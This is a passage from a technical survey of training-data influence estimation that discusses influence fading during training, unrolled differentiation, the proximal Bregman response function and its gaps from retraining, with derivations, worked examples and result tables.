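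Schioppa and colleagues tested how quickly the scores lose their predictive value by continuing training from a saved checkpoint and subtracting 1/100 of one example's loss at each step. They compared the test losses with those from a run that used the same batches but subtracted nothing, which removed any drift shared by both runs. Each trial covered 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and they ran 25 trials for BERT on SST-2 and 9 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10.

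For BERT, the correlation between influence scores and effects was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation for TracIn peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. The correlation also peaked and then declined for two other transformers, one for text and one for images. Influence scores computed with conjugate gradient did not predict the effects at any stage, so the researchers used a related solver that can handle negative eigenvalues.

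These results are the basis for their view that influence scores predict only a short period of further training, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The scores came from the starting checkpoint, and the table shows that the true rate of change s is different at every step, so old scores would become less accurate even if linear extrapolation worked perfectly. The change in weight was also large, since 1/100 is 500 times the weight of one image among CIFAR-10's 50,000. The two runs would probably stay close for longer if only one image were removed.

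The results from Wei and colleagues also suggest that fading is not inevitable. They removed one example's ordinary weight and averaged over batch orders, and on tabular data their influence scores stayed accurate for hundreds of epochs in some cases. However, those networks were much smaller, and the scores were inaccurate from the start on SST-2 and CIFAR-10.

Schioppa and colleagues propose using influence scores to correct a model's mistakes, a task that needs only a few training steps. One method finds the 50 training examples that most support a wrong prediction on a test example, relabels them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tunes on them for at most 50 steps. The other fine-tunes on the 50 examples that most oppose the prediction, with their labels unchanged. For comparison, they relabelled random training examples that had the wrongly predicted label.

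On SST-2, both methods corrected far more mistakes than the random choice did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. The opposing examples did not help there, because only 54% of them had the label the test image needed.

These two datasets have few labelling errors, so the relabelling mostly gave training examples false labels. A more realistic test used comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The researchers found 14 misclassified comments for which a highly ranked training comment had the wrong label. Correcting that label and fine-tuning on the comment fixed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, against 5.1 when they shuffled the training comments among the test comments. The sample was small and hand-picked, so these averages are only illustrative.

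### Influence at different stages of training

An example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured influence at each checkpoint of a two-layer linear network as it learned the features of animals and plants. They used the Bayesian method described earlier, which does not need a converged model. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species.

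The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while the network was separating animals from plants. It then became harmful, especially when the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example and comparing the losses at each step gave a similar pattern. In another test, Lee and colleagues left an example out for only a short part of training. Leaving it out had the largest effect at the point of peak influence.

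They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The influence between tokens that repeat a pattern from earlier in the text grew from about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict each other very early in training but soon made each other harder to predict. These results are averages over classes of tokens and were not checked by retraining. But in a small language model, giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the model began to learn them sped up that learning more than doing so earlier.

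Influence scores from two checkpoints can have opposite signs for the same pair of examples and both be correct, because each describes the model's sensitivity at one stage of training, whereas the leave-one-out effect at the end of training depends on all the stages.

### Averaging over checkpoints and models

Adding up scores from several checkpoints is one way to cover the whole of training. Lee and colleagues point out that positive and negative influences from different stages may then cancel. This is not an error if the aim is to estimate the total effect, but it hides examples that had large, opposite effects at two stages.

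Equal weighting is a more serious problem. In the equation for sₜ, each later step multiplies an earlier contribution by 1 − ησ. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of σ = 1, only about 0.5% of a contribution remains after 50 steps. A plain sum such as TracIn's counts the full contribution, so it gives too much weight to early checkpoints in high-curvature directions.

Schioppa and colleagues tried TracIn with three checkpoints on BERT and found no improvement over one; the peak correlation was slightly lower. But they were predicting the effect of further training from a given checkpoint, to which earlier checkpoints have little relevance. The test doesn't show whether using several checkpoints would help predict the effect of retraining from scratch.

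Averaging over independently trained models, by contrast, is meant to remove effects specific to one run. K and Søgaard found that this improved the consistency of TracIn scores but not of influence scores. Wei and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the effects of further training poorly when computed from a single model. They note that TRAK's developers got much better results by combining many models, but the developers were predicting the outcome of retraining from scratch. Independently trained models end at different weights, so there is less reason to expect their average to describe how one particular model responds to further training.

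### When unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions

Unrolled differentiation follows the actual path of training, so it requires neither a convex loss nor a converged model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove that after enough training it nevertheless gives almost the same answer as the influence function. If stochastic gradient descent approaches a local minimum θ*, then sₜ approaches

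H⁺ ∇L(z, θ*) + n.

Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. The term n lies in the Hessian's null space, the set of directions with no curvature, and it need not settle to a fixed value. The main assumptions are:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change abruptly, and the weights and sₜ remain bounded.
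- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, slowly enough for training to reach a minimum but fast enough for the noise from random batches to die away.
- At a minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima are not arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough.

The form of this result follows from the earlier table. A minimum has no directions of negative curvature, and where the curvature is positive, s settles at the influence formula's value. In a flat direction, both the curvature term and the example's gradient vanish, so s keeps its value from earlier training. The term n therefore depends on the training path and cannot be calculated from the final weights alone. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, n is zero throughout.

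Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a network that predicts concrete strength. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training, and was higher for smaller learning rates. The gradient of the network's test output had only a tiny component in the null space, so leaving out n changed the predictions little. This was one small regression task, and larger networks may behave differently.

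The theorem and the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues observed apply under different conditions. The theorem describes a run that settles into a local minimum, where positive curvature pulls slightly different runs back together. A ResNet with a Hessian eigenvalue of −5 is not at a local minimum. The relevant result for a given model depends on how far its training has gone, which one can check by looking for large negative eigenvalues.

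The 90% figure compares the two predictions with each other, not with retraining. Both predictions are derivatives, so they describe the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, which can differ in kind from the effect of removing the example completely. In the earlier model with two weights, removing example B and retraining from a cold start changed the model's second weight from 1 to 0, but the influence function predicted no effect. Unrolled differentiation also predicts no effect, because reducing B's weight by any amount short of removal only slows training, and the model's second weight still eventually reaches 1.

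## The proximal Bregman response function

An influence score has no clear meaning if the model has not converged or if its loss has many minima. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, treat these as the two conceptual problems with using influence functions on modern networks. Bae and colleagues had addressed both by replacing the training loss with an objective that the current parameters already minimise, even if training stopped before convergence. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how that minimum moves as example z is given less weight, and the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate is its first-order approximation.

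### The Bregman divergence

The new objective needs a measure of how far a network's outputs have moved from their current values. Let ℓ(u) be the loss on one training example when the network's outputs are u. Assume that ℓ is convex in u, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The Bregman divergence between new outputs u and current outputs uˢ is

D(u, uˢ) = ℓ(u) − ℓ(uˢ) − ∇ℓ(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ).

This is the height of the loss at u above its tangent at uˢ. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when u = uˢ. It is named after the mathematician Lev Bregman, who introduced it in 1967.

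For squared error with label y, ℓ(u) = ½(u − y)², and the label cancels:

D(u, uˢ) = ½(u − y)² − ½(uˢ − y)² − (uˢ − y)(u − uˢ) = ½(u − uˢ)².

For cross-entropy, the outputs are scores that the softmax function turns into class probabilities p, and the loss is

ℓ(u) = log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ) − u_y.

The label affects only the last term, which is linear in the outputs. Subtracting the tangent removes anything linear, so the label cancels again and leaves

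D(u, uˢ) = Σⱼ pˢⱼ log(pˢⱼ / pⱼ),

where pˢ are the current probabilities. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The divergence does not use the label, so it penalises any change in a prediction, including an improvement. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Raising this to 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.105 to 0.051 but raises the divergence from 0 to 0.021. Lowering the probability to 0.85 also raises the divergence, to 0.011. Bae and colleagues point out that minimising the divergence amounts to training on a dataset with the network's own current predictions as the labels.

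### The objective

Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped, whether or not it had converged, and let uᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on training example i. The PBRF is

ρ(ε) = the θ that minimises Q(θ, ε),

where

Q(θ, ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θˢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the whole training set, including z, close to what they are now. The second rewards a higher loss on z, which pushes the network away from whatever it learned from that example. The third, the proximity term, keeps the weights themselves close to θˢ, and its strength λ is the damping used in the influence score. As before, ε = 1/N corresponds to removing z. (Grosse and colleagues give z extra weight instead of less, so in their version removal corresponds to ε = −1/N.)

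Rewarding a higher loss might seem likely to drive the loss on z to infinity. But z also appears in the first term, and at ε = 1/N its two appearances combine to

(1/N) [D_z(u, uˢ) − ℓ_z(u)] = −(1/N) [ℓ_z(uˢ) + ∇ℓ_z(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)].

The curvature of the loss on z cancels, leaving a term that is linear in the network's outputs for z. The terms for the other N − 1 examples and the proximity term counteract it. If the outputs are linear in the weights, the quadratic proximity penalty eventually outgrows the linear term. In a deep network, however, an output that multiplies three weights together can grow faster than the quadratic penalty. Q may then have no global minimum at ε = 1/N, and in practice the PBRF means the nearby minimum that training from θˢ reaches.

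This difficulty doesn't arise at ε = 0, where only the first and third terms remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a global minimum of Q(θ, 0). This argument doesn't require the training loss to have a zero gradient at θˢ or to be convex in the weights. When λ is above zero, θˢ is the only global minimum, because any other weights have a positive proximity penalty. Without damping (λ = 0), all weights that give the same training-set predictions as θˢ would also minimise Q(θ, 0).

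### Deriving the influence estimate

The derivation follows the same route as the one for the ordinary response function, but it now starts from a point that really is a minimum. As in the Gauss-Newton matrix G, Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the outputs uᵢ and Bᵢ the second derivatives of the loss. At the minimum ρ(ε), the gradient of Q is zero:

(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ [∇ℓᵢ(uᵢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uᵢˢ)] − ε ∇L(z, ρ) + λ(ρ − θˢ) = 0.

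Here Jᵢ and uᵢ depend on ρ(ε), while the current outputs uᵢˢ are constants. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0, where ρ(0) = θˢ, changes each term as follows:

1. The product rule splits the first term in two. One part multiplies the derivative of Jᵢ by the difference in brackets, which is zero at θˢ, so this part vanishes. The other part multiplies Jᵢᵀ by the derivative of the bracket, which is BᵢJᵢρ′(0). Averaged over the training set, this gives (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ ρ′(0) = Gρ′(0).
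2. The second term gives −∇L(z, θˢ), plus a part multiplied by ε, which is zero.
3. The proximity term gives λρ′(0).

Together,

(G + λI) ρ′(0) = ∇L(z, θˢ),

ρ′(0) = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

As before, extrapolating to ε = 1/N and applying the chain rule gives the score, now in its damped Gauss-Newton form:

influence score = (1/N) ∇L(z_test, θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

Bae and colleagues differentiated the objective in this way only for models linear in their weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument for nonlinear networks. It assumes that the outputs and the loss are twice continuously differentiable, which is not true everywhere for a ReLU network. The argument needs no further assumption, because damping makes G + λI invertible.

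The Gauss-Newton matrix only approximates the Hessian H, because it drops R, the part that contains the network's own curvature. For the PBRF objective, dropping R loses nothing at the current weights. R is exactly zero there, because each output's curvature is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero. In the earlier two-weight network, the error of 0.1 caused the negative eigenvalue. The divergence in effect replaces the target with the network's own prediction, which removes both the error and the negative eigenvalue.

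*Steering by Influence* describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true of the derivative at ε = 0, but the PBRF and the score can differ at ε = 1/N because ρ may be nonlinear in ε between those two values.

The same work interprets the inverse matrix as shrinking the directions in which a small step would change many of the model's predictions on the training data. An example therefore gets a large score if downweighting it can change the test loss while leaving most other predictions alone. This differs slightly from the classical interpretation, which penalizes increases in the other examples' loss. The PBRF penalizes any change in their predictions, even one that would reduce their loss.

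### Five steps from retraining to a score

The PBRF lies partway between leave-one-out (LOO) retraining and the score a practitioner computes. Bae and colleagues connect the two with a series of calculations, each of which makes one change to the previous calculation.

| Calculation | Objective | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) | Initial weights |
| Warm-start retraining | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) | θˢ |
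| Proximal warm start | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ |
| PBRF | Q(θ, ε) | θˢ |
| Linearised PBRF | ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀ(G + λI)(θ − θˢ) − ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀ(θ − θˢ) | θˢ |
| Influence estimate | Approximate solution of the linearised PBRF | – |

The linearised PBRF replaces the network's outputs with a linear function of the weights, each training loss with a quadratic function of the outputs, and the loss on z with its tangent. Setting the gradient of the resulting objective to zero gives θ − θˢ = ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), which is ερ′(0). The differences between successive rows of the table are:

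- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between cold-start and warm-start retraining.
- The **proximity gap** is the effect of adding the proximity term to warm-start retraining. Because damping acts much like early stopping, the proximal warm start resembles a short retraining run.
- The **non-convergence gap** is the effect of replacing the training loss J with the Bregman divergence. It includes the drift that further training would cause even with nothing removed.
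- The **linearisation error** is the difference between the PBRF and the linearised PBRF. It grows when ε is large or the PBRF bends sharply.
- The **solver error** is the difference between the exact solution of the linearised PBRF and what an approximate method such as LiSSA returns.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between the correct answers to two different questions. For example, cold-start retraining shows what a new model would be like without z, while warm-start retraining shows how the existing model would change if training continued without z. Solving either problem more accurately would not make the answers agree. The two errors come from approximating a single target, the PBRF, so a better solver would reduce the solver error and a higher-order expansion could reduce the linearisation error.

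They also argue that the non-convergence gap can count in favour of influence functions. Someone who wants to know what z contributed isn't interested in the effect of extra training, which can dominate the result of retraining an unconverged model. This defence doesn't apply to the warm-start gap. Cold-start retraining measures what a model trained from scratch without z would do, so for a user who wants to know that, the gap is an error in the estimate.

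The five differences add up exactly to the difference between cold-start retraining and the influence estimate. Because they can cancel each other, the sum of their sizes is only an upper limit on the size of the disagreement. They cover only the error in the predicted weights, not the error that the chain rule adds to the predicted test loss.

To measure the steps, Bae and colleagues ran each optimisation. If the original training took K epochs, they gave the cold start 1.5K epochs and each run from θˢ another 0.5K, so that every network had the same total training. Each removed example required five such runs, or 100 for the 20 examples they removed from each network. The three gaps were generally much larger than the two errors.

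Since 0.5K epochs may not be enough to reach a minimum, unfinished optimisation may account for part of each measured difference. This matters most for the solver error. The measurement compares LiSSA's output with a linearised PBRF that also came from a limited run of gradient descent, so either could cause a discrepancy. Because G + λI is positive definite, the linearised PBRF has an exact solution, which one could compute directly for a small network.

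The PBRF is no harder to optimise than the training loss. The experimenter records the network's current outputs on the training set, uses them in place of the labels, and continues training from θˢ with the two extra terms. By contrast, experimenters who wanted influence scores to match retraining had often added strong weight decay or trained for much longer than usual, which made their networks less like those used in practice.

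### The mean example, stopped early

The model that predicts a single number θ for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how the PBRF differs from the other quantities. Suppose training stops at θˢ = 3 instead of reaching the mean, 4, and we want to estimate the effect of removing 10, at first without damping.

Continuing to train without the number 10 moves θ from 3 to 2, while continuing with all four numbers moves it from 3 to 4. The effect of removing 10 is the difference between these two results, −2, which is the same as in the converged model.

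The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 3 − 10 = −7, and the curvature G is 1, so the influence estimate is −7/4 = −1.75. Koh and Liang had already explained why such an estimate should not match the raw shift of −1. They showed that a Newton step from unconverged weights is approximately the influence estimate plus a drift, which is the same whichever example one removes. Here the drift is +1, so the sum is 1 − 1.75 = −0.75. The remaining difference from −1 comes from terms they dropped.

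For the PBRF, each of the four divergences is ½(θ − 3)², so the objective is

Q(θ, ¼) = ½(θ − 3)² − ⅛(θ − 10)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives (θ − 3) − ¼(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 0.67 and the shift is −2.33.

The PBRF removes the drift, but it still does not equal the −2 due to removal. It uses the error on the number 10 at the current estimate, which is 7, while the error in the converged model is 6. The PBRF is therefore 7/6 times the true effect. Replacing the training loss with the divergence holds the model where it is, whereas the true effect comes from finishing training and then removing the example.

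The influence estimate of −1.75 is again 3/4 of the PBRF, because it ignores the removed example's curvature. It is closer than the PBRF to the actual effect of removal, −2, but only because the two discrepancies partly cancel: 7/6 × 3/4 = 7/8. An estimate can therefore approximate the PBRF poorly and still be close to the effect of removal.

With damping of λ = 0.5, the influence estimate becomes −1.75/1.5 = −1.17. The PBRF objective gains the term ¼(θ − 3)², and its minimum moves to 1.6, a shift of −1.4. The table gives the whole series from retraining to a computed estimate. LiSSA stops after two terms, with a step size of 0.5, so that the computed estimate includes some solver error.

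| Calculation | Shift in θ from 3 | Change from the row above | Name of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | −1.00 | – | – |
| Warm-start retraining | −1.00 | 0.00 | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | −0.60 | +0.40 | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | −1.40 | −0.80 | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | −1.17 | +0.23 | Linearisation error |
| LiSSA, two terms | −1.09 | +0.07 | Solver error |

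The warm-start gap is zero because this loss has only one minimum. The sizes of the five changes add up to 1.5, but the final estimate differs from retraining by only 0.09. That agreement is a coincidence, because the raw retraining result includes drift, which makes it a poor measure of the effect of removing the number 10. Without the drift, that effect is still −2.

Damping also changes the target, the PBRF, from −2.33 to −1.4, because λ is part of its definition. The influence estimate is now 83% of the PBRF instead of 75%, because the removed example supplies a smaller share of the total curvature. But both are now further from −2. An influence estimate can therefore closely match the PBRF at one value of λ and still be a poor estimate of the effect of removal.

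### Linearisation error when removing a group

All the linearisation error in this example comes from replacing the loss on the removed number, 10, with its tangent, which omits the loss's curvature. The output is already linear in θ and the loss is already quadratic, so the other approximations add no error. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same omission when a group of examples is removed. The PBRF extends to groups by subtracting the loss on every member, and the standard influence estimate for the group is the sum of its members' estimates.

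Adding individual influence estimates can miss a large effect. In the undamped example, the model predicts 3, so its error on the number 3 is zero, and so is that number's influence estimate. Removing 3 and 10 together therefore has the same estimated effect as removing 10 alone, −1.75. But the PBRF shift grows from −2.33 to −3.5, because only two numbers are left to limit how far the prediction moves.

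Choi and colleagues correct for this by restoring a Gauss-Newton approximation of the group's curvature. In the example, the full correction replaces the curvature of 1 with ½, which gives −1.75/½ = −3.5, exactly the PBRF. For real networks, they sort the group's members into clusters and use the corrected objective to choose a weight for each cluster's contribution. This predicted the PBRF's effect on test loss better than the plain sum did. The correction would still not be exact in a nonlinear network, because the outputs don't change linearly with the weights.

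## Whether the proximal Bregman response is the right target

The PBRF can explain the poor correlations with retraining only if practical influence estimates match it, which experiments can test. Even if they do match, the PBRF may not be what users of influence scores want to know.

### The sizes of the five terms

Bae and colleagues measured the three gaps and two errors that separate cold-start retraining from the influence estimate. For each model, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of successive networks on the training data. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) here is a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and an autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. All the MNIST networks except the autoencoder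 used a tenth of the dataset.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
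| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In most of the neural networks, the gaps are far larger than the errors. ResNet-20's smallest gap is about 2,000 times its larger error. The transformer has the largest errors, but its smallest gap is still six times its larger error. AlexNet is a partial exception because its proximity gap is smaller than its solver error. On CIFAR-10, the proximity and non-convergence gaps of the same four convolutional networks ranged from 2.9 to 6.5, and neither error exceeded 0.073.

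Some of these averages may depend on very few removals. For the MLP on MNIST, the reported spread of the warm-start gap is 0.732, more than three times the average of 0.208. If the spread is the standard deviation over the 20 removals, a single removal with a gap of about 3.4 could account for nearly all the spread and most of the average.

The distances are also hard to interpret without knowing how far removing one example moves the outputs. A linearisation error of 0.000 could mean that the straight-line estimate is accurate, or that taking one image out of 6,000 hardly moves either network. If the PBRF moved the outputs by 0.0004 and the estimate by 0.0002, the estimate would be wrong by half and the table would still show 0.000. The table therefore shows that the gaps account for most of the disagreement with retraining, but not that the estimates predict the PBRF well.

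Bae and colleagues then varied the training conditions for the MLP on MNIST:

- **More damping** reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. It therefore brings the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF away from retraining.
- **More weight decay** reduced all five terms, because it makes the training loss behave more like a strictly convex one.
- **Longer training** reduced the non-convergence gap.
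- **Removing more examples** sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap.

### Correlations with the PBRF and with retraining

A better test of accuracy is whether influence scores predict changes in test loss. For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the scores with the changes produced by cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. Each cell shows the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation.

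| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The contrast is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 removals per network. The approximate 95% confidence interval for ResNet-20's Pearson correlation is 0.57 to 0.92 with the PBRF and −0.37 to 0.51 with cold-start retraining. The correlation with the PBRF is at least 0.93 for each of the other four networks.

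The negative correlations with retraining deserve less weight. The MLP's correlation is −0.55, but its Spearman correlation is 0.01, which suggests that one or two extreme values produced the −0.55. Another table in the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison.

LeNet's influence scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52. Ranking examples by these scores would therefore probably put the most influential ones at the top but order the rest poorly, even when the PBRF is the standard.

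For the MLPs, agreement with the PBRF also depended on the curvature matrix. Across four datasets, scores computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix G had Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with the PBRF, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for scores computed with the exact Hessian. This drop is expected because G, unlike the Hessian of the training loss, is the exact curvature of the PBRF's divergence term at the current weights.

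Other researchers have since adopted the PBRF as a benchmark. Grosse and colleagues used it to test EK-FAC before applying the method to large language models. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster at computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product. The PBRF works well as a benchmark because it defines a definite answer that the solver and the curvature approximation should reproduce.

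### Removing groups of examples

Choi and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, removing groups instead of single examples. For each setting, they drew 100 random groups and optimised the full nonlinear PBRF for each. They compared the resulting changes in loss on 100 test examples with the sum of the group members' influence scores.

They report both the Spearman correlation and R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the variation in the true effects. Unlike a correlation, R² falls when every estimate is too small by the same factor. The table gives the median over test examples.

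| Model and data | Share removed | Spearman | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dog and fish photographs | 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 |
| Logistic regression, dog and fish photographs | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 |
| MLP, MNIST | 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 |
| MLP, MNIST | 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 |

The summed scores rank the groups almost perfectly, even when 18,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images are removed. The magnitudes of the scores are less accurate, and R² falls as the groups grow. Most of that error arises because the plain sum omits the curvature of the removed examples' own losses. Including this curvature in full raised R² from 0.862 to 0.990 for the photographs and from 0.978 to 0.999 for MNIST with 10% of the images removed.

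These results are for heavily damped estimates. Choi and colleagues used damping of 0.01 for the photographs, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, whereas Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for all their image networks. Since heavier damping reduces the linearisation error, the near-perfect rankings may not hold for lightly damped scores.

### Whether the agreement was guaranteed

One objection is that the PBRF was defined to match the estimator. The damped Gauss-Newton score is the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0, so the two must agree for a small enough change in an example's weight. The experiments show only that a change of 1/N is usually small enough and that LiSSA solves the equations accurately enough.

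Other scores also have targets of this kind. A gradient dot product, for example, closely predicts the effect of one small gradient step that raises the loss on a training example, whether or not anyone cares about that effect. A close match to its own target therefore doesn't show that one score is more useful than another.

The same circularity exists in the classical case, where the influence function is the derivative of the ordinary response function. Nobody objects there, because the response function leads to the leave-one-out (LOO) effect, which people already wanted to know. The PBRF agrees with that effect in the simplest cases. For example, the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 reaches θ = 4 after training, and both the undamped PBRF for removing 10 and retraining without it give θ = 2. The undamped PBRF also matches retraining for any fully trained linear model without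 weight decay, if the loss has a single minimum both with and without the removed example.

For neural networks, Bae and colleagues provide a less circular test, which they call two-stage retraining. They continue training from the current weights θˢ twice, once on all the data and once without example z. They then add the difference between the two final weights to θˢ and measure the test loss there. Taking the difference removes most of the drift from extra training, and the test uses neither damping nor a Bregman divergence.

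The table shows how well influence scores for MLPs matched each benchmark, again as Pearson and Spearman correlations. These scores used the exact Hessian.

| Data | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.88 |

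The scores predicted two-stage retraining much better than they predicted ordinary warm-start retraining on all four datasets, which is the best answer to the charge of circularity. Bae and colleagues did devise two-stage retraining to capture what influence functions compute, but it consists of ordinary training runs, so its definition did not guarantee a match with the damped formula. The better match suggests that a good part of the disagreement with warm-start retraining came from extra training rather than errors in the scores.

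However, the scores correlate less with two-stage retraining than with the PBRF in every case, so testing against the PBRF somewhat overstates how well they predict two-stage retraining. All four networks were also small MLPs. Wei and colleagues, who also subtracted the results of a run with no data removed, found that influence scores did much worse on CIFAR-10 and on sentences labelled by sentiment than on tabular data. Two-stage retraining also starts from the trained weights, so it doesn't explain why the scores disagree with cold-start retraining.

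### The analyst's choice of damping

The PBRF also depends on the damping λ, which the analyst chooses. Two analysts with the same network and data can therefore have different targets, and each can report that their influence scores match their own target.

With heavy damping, an influence estimate can closely match the PBRF even when the PBRF is far from the actual effect of removing a training example. If training in the mean example stops at θ = 3, the actual effect of removing the number 10 is a shift of −2. With λ = 9, the PBRF is −1.75/9.75 = −0.179 and the influence estimate is −1.75/10 = −0.175. The estimate is 97.5% of the PBRF, which is itself only 9% of the actual effect.

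Damping can shrink some effects more than others, so it matters even to users who care only about the ranking. In the earlier model with two weights and a nearly flat direction, examples a and b changed places at a damping of about 0.012. A high correlation with the PBRF at one value of λ is no reason to prefer that ranking to the one at another value.

Someone who wants to predict the result of a short fine-tuning run could choose the damping λ to match the run's length. On a quadratic loss, damping of about 1/(ηT) mimics T steps of further training at learning rate η. At a learning rate of 0.1, damping of 0.001 corresponds to about 10,000 steps, and damping of 0.3 to about 33.

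Analysts rarely choose λ this way, so a claim that influence scores match the PBRF is informative only if it comes with the value of λ and a reason for choosing it.

### Unlearning an example and never having seen it

The PBRF can give a very different answer from retraining from scratch without an example. It starts from a model already trained on that example, then raises the loss on it while keeping the other predictions roughly the same.

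Suppose the network fits z perfectly, so that the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's outputs is zero. At ε = 1/N, the two terms in the PBRF objective that involve z add up to a constant. The remaining terms are smallest at the current weights, so the PBRF leaves them unchanged. It therefore assigns zero effect to every training example that the network fits perfectly, no matter how much the network learned from it.

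For instance, in the earlier model with two training examples, retraining from the initial weights without example B gives a second weight of 0 instead of 1, but the PBRF keeps it at 1. Zhang and Zhang found that influence scores understate leave-one-out effects in wide networks that fit their training labels closely. In the two-example model, the PBRF itself understates the effect, so a better solver or a higher-order expansion can't correct the error.

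This matters most for memorised examples. If a fact or an unusual label appears only once in the training data and the network has learned it completely, retraining without that example would probably make the network lose it, but the PBRF would be close to zero.

In the PBRF's defence, it describes a change that a developer might want to make to an existing model. To make a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch, the developer has to adjust its current weights while preserving its other behaviour. The weakness is also less severe when training leaves some error on most examples, as it often does in a language model that sees each passage only once.

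That defence doesn't help people who want to know how the model would have turned out without the data. Someone who asks for their data to be deleted may want the model to be as if it had never been trained on them. Someone who claims payment for a contribution wants to know what the model would lack without it, and an investigator tracing the cause of a harmful behaviour wants to know whether it would have appeared without the suspect data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that acting on inaccurate influence scores could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of the wrong data. Showing that the scores match the PBRF would not remove these risks.

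### Finding mislabelled examples

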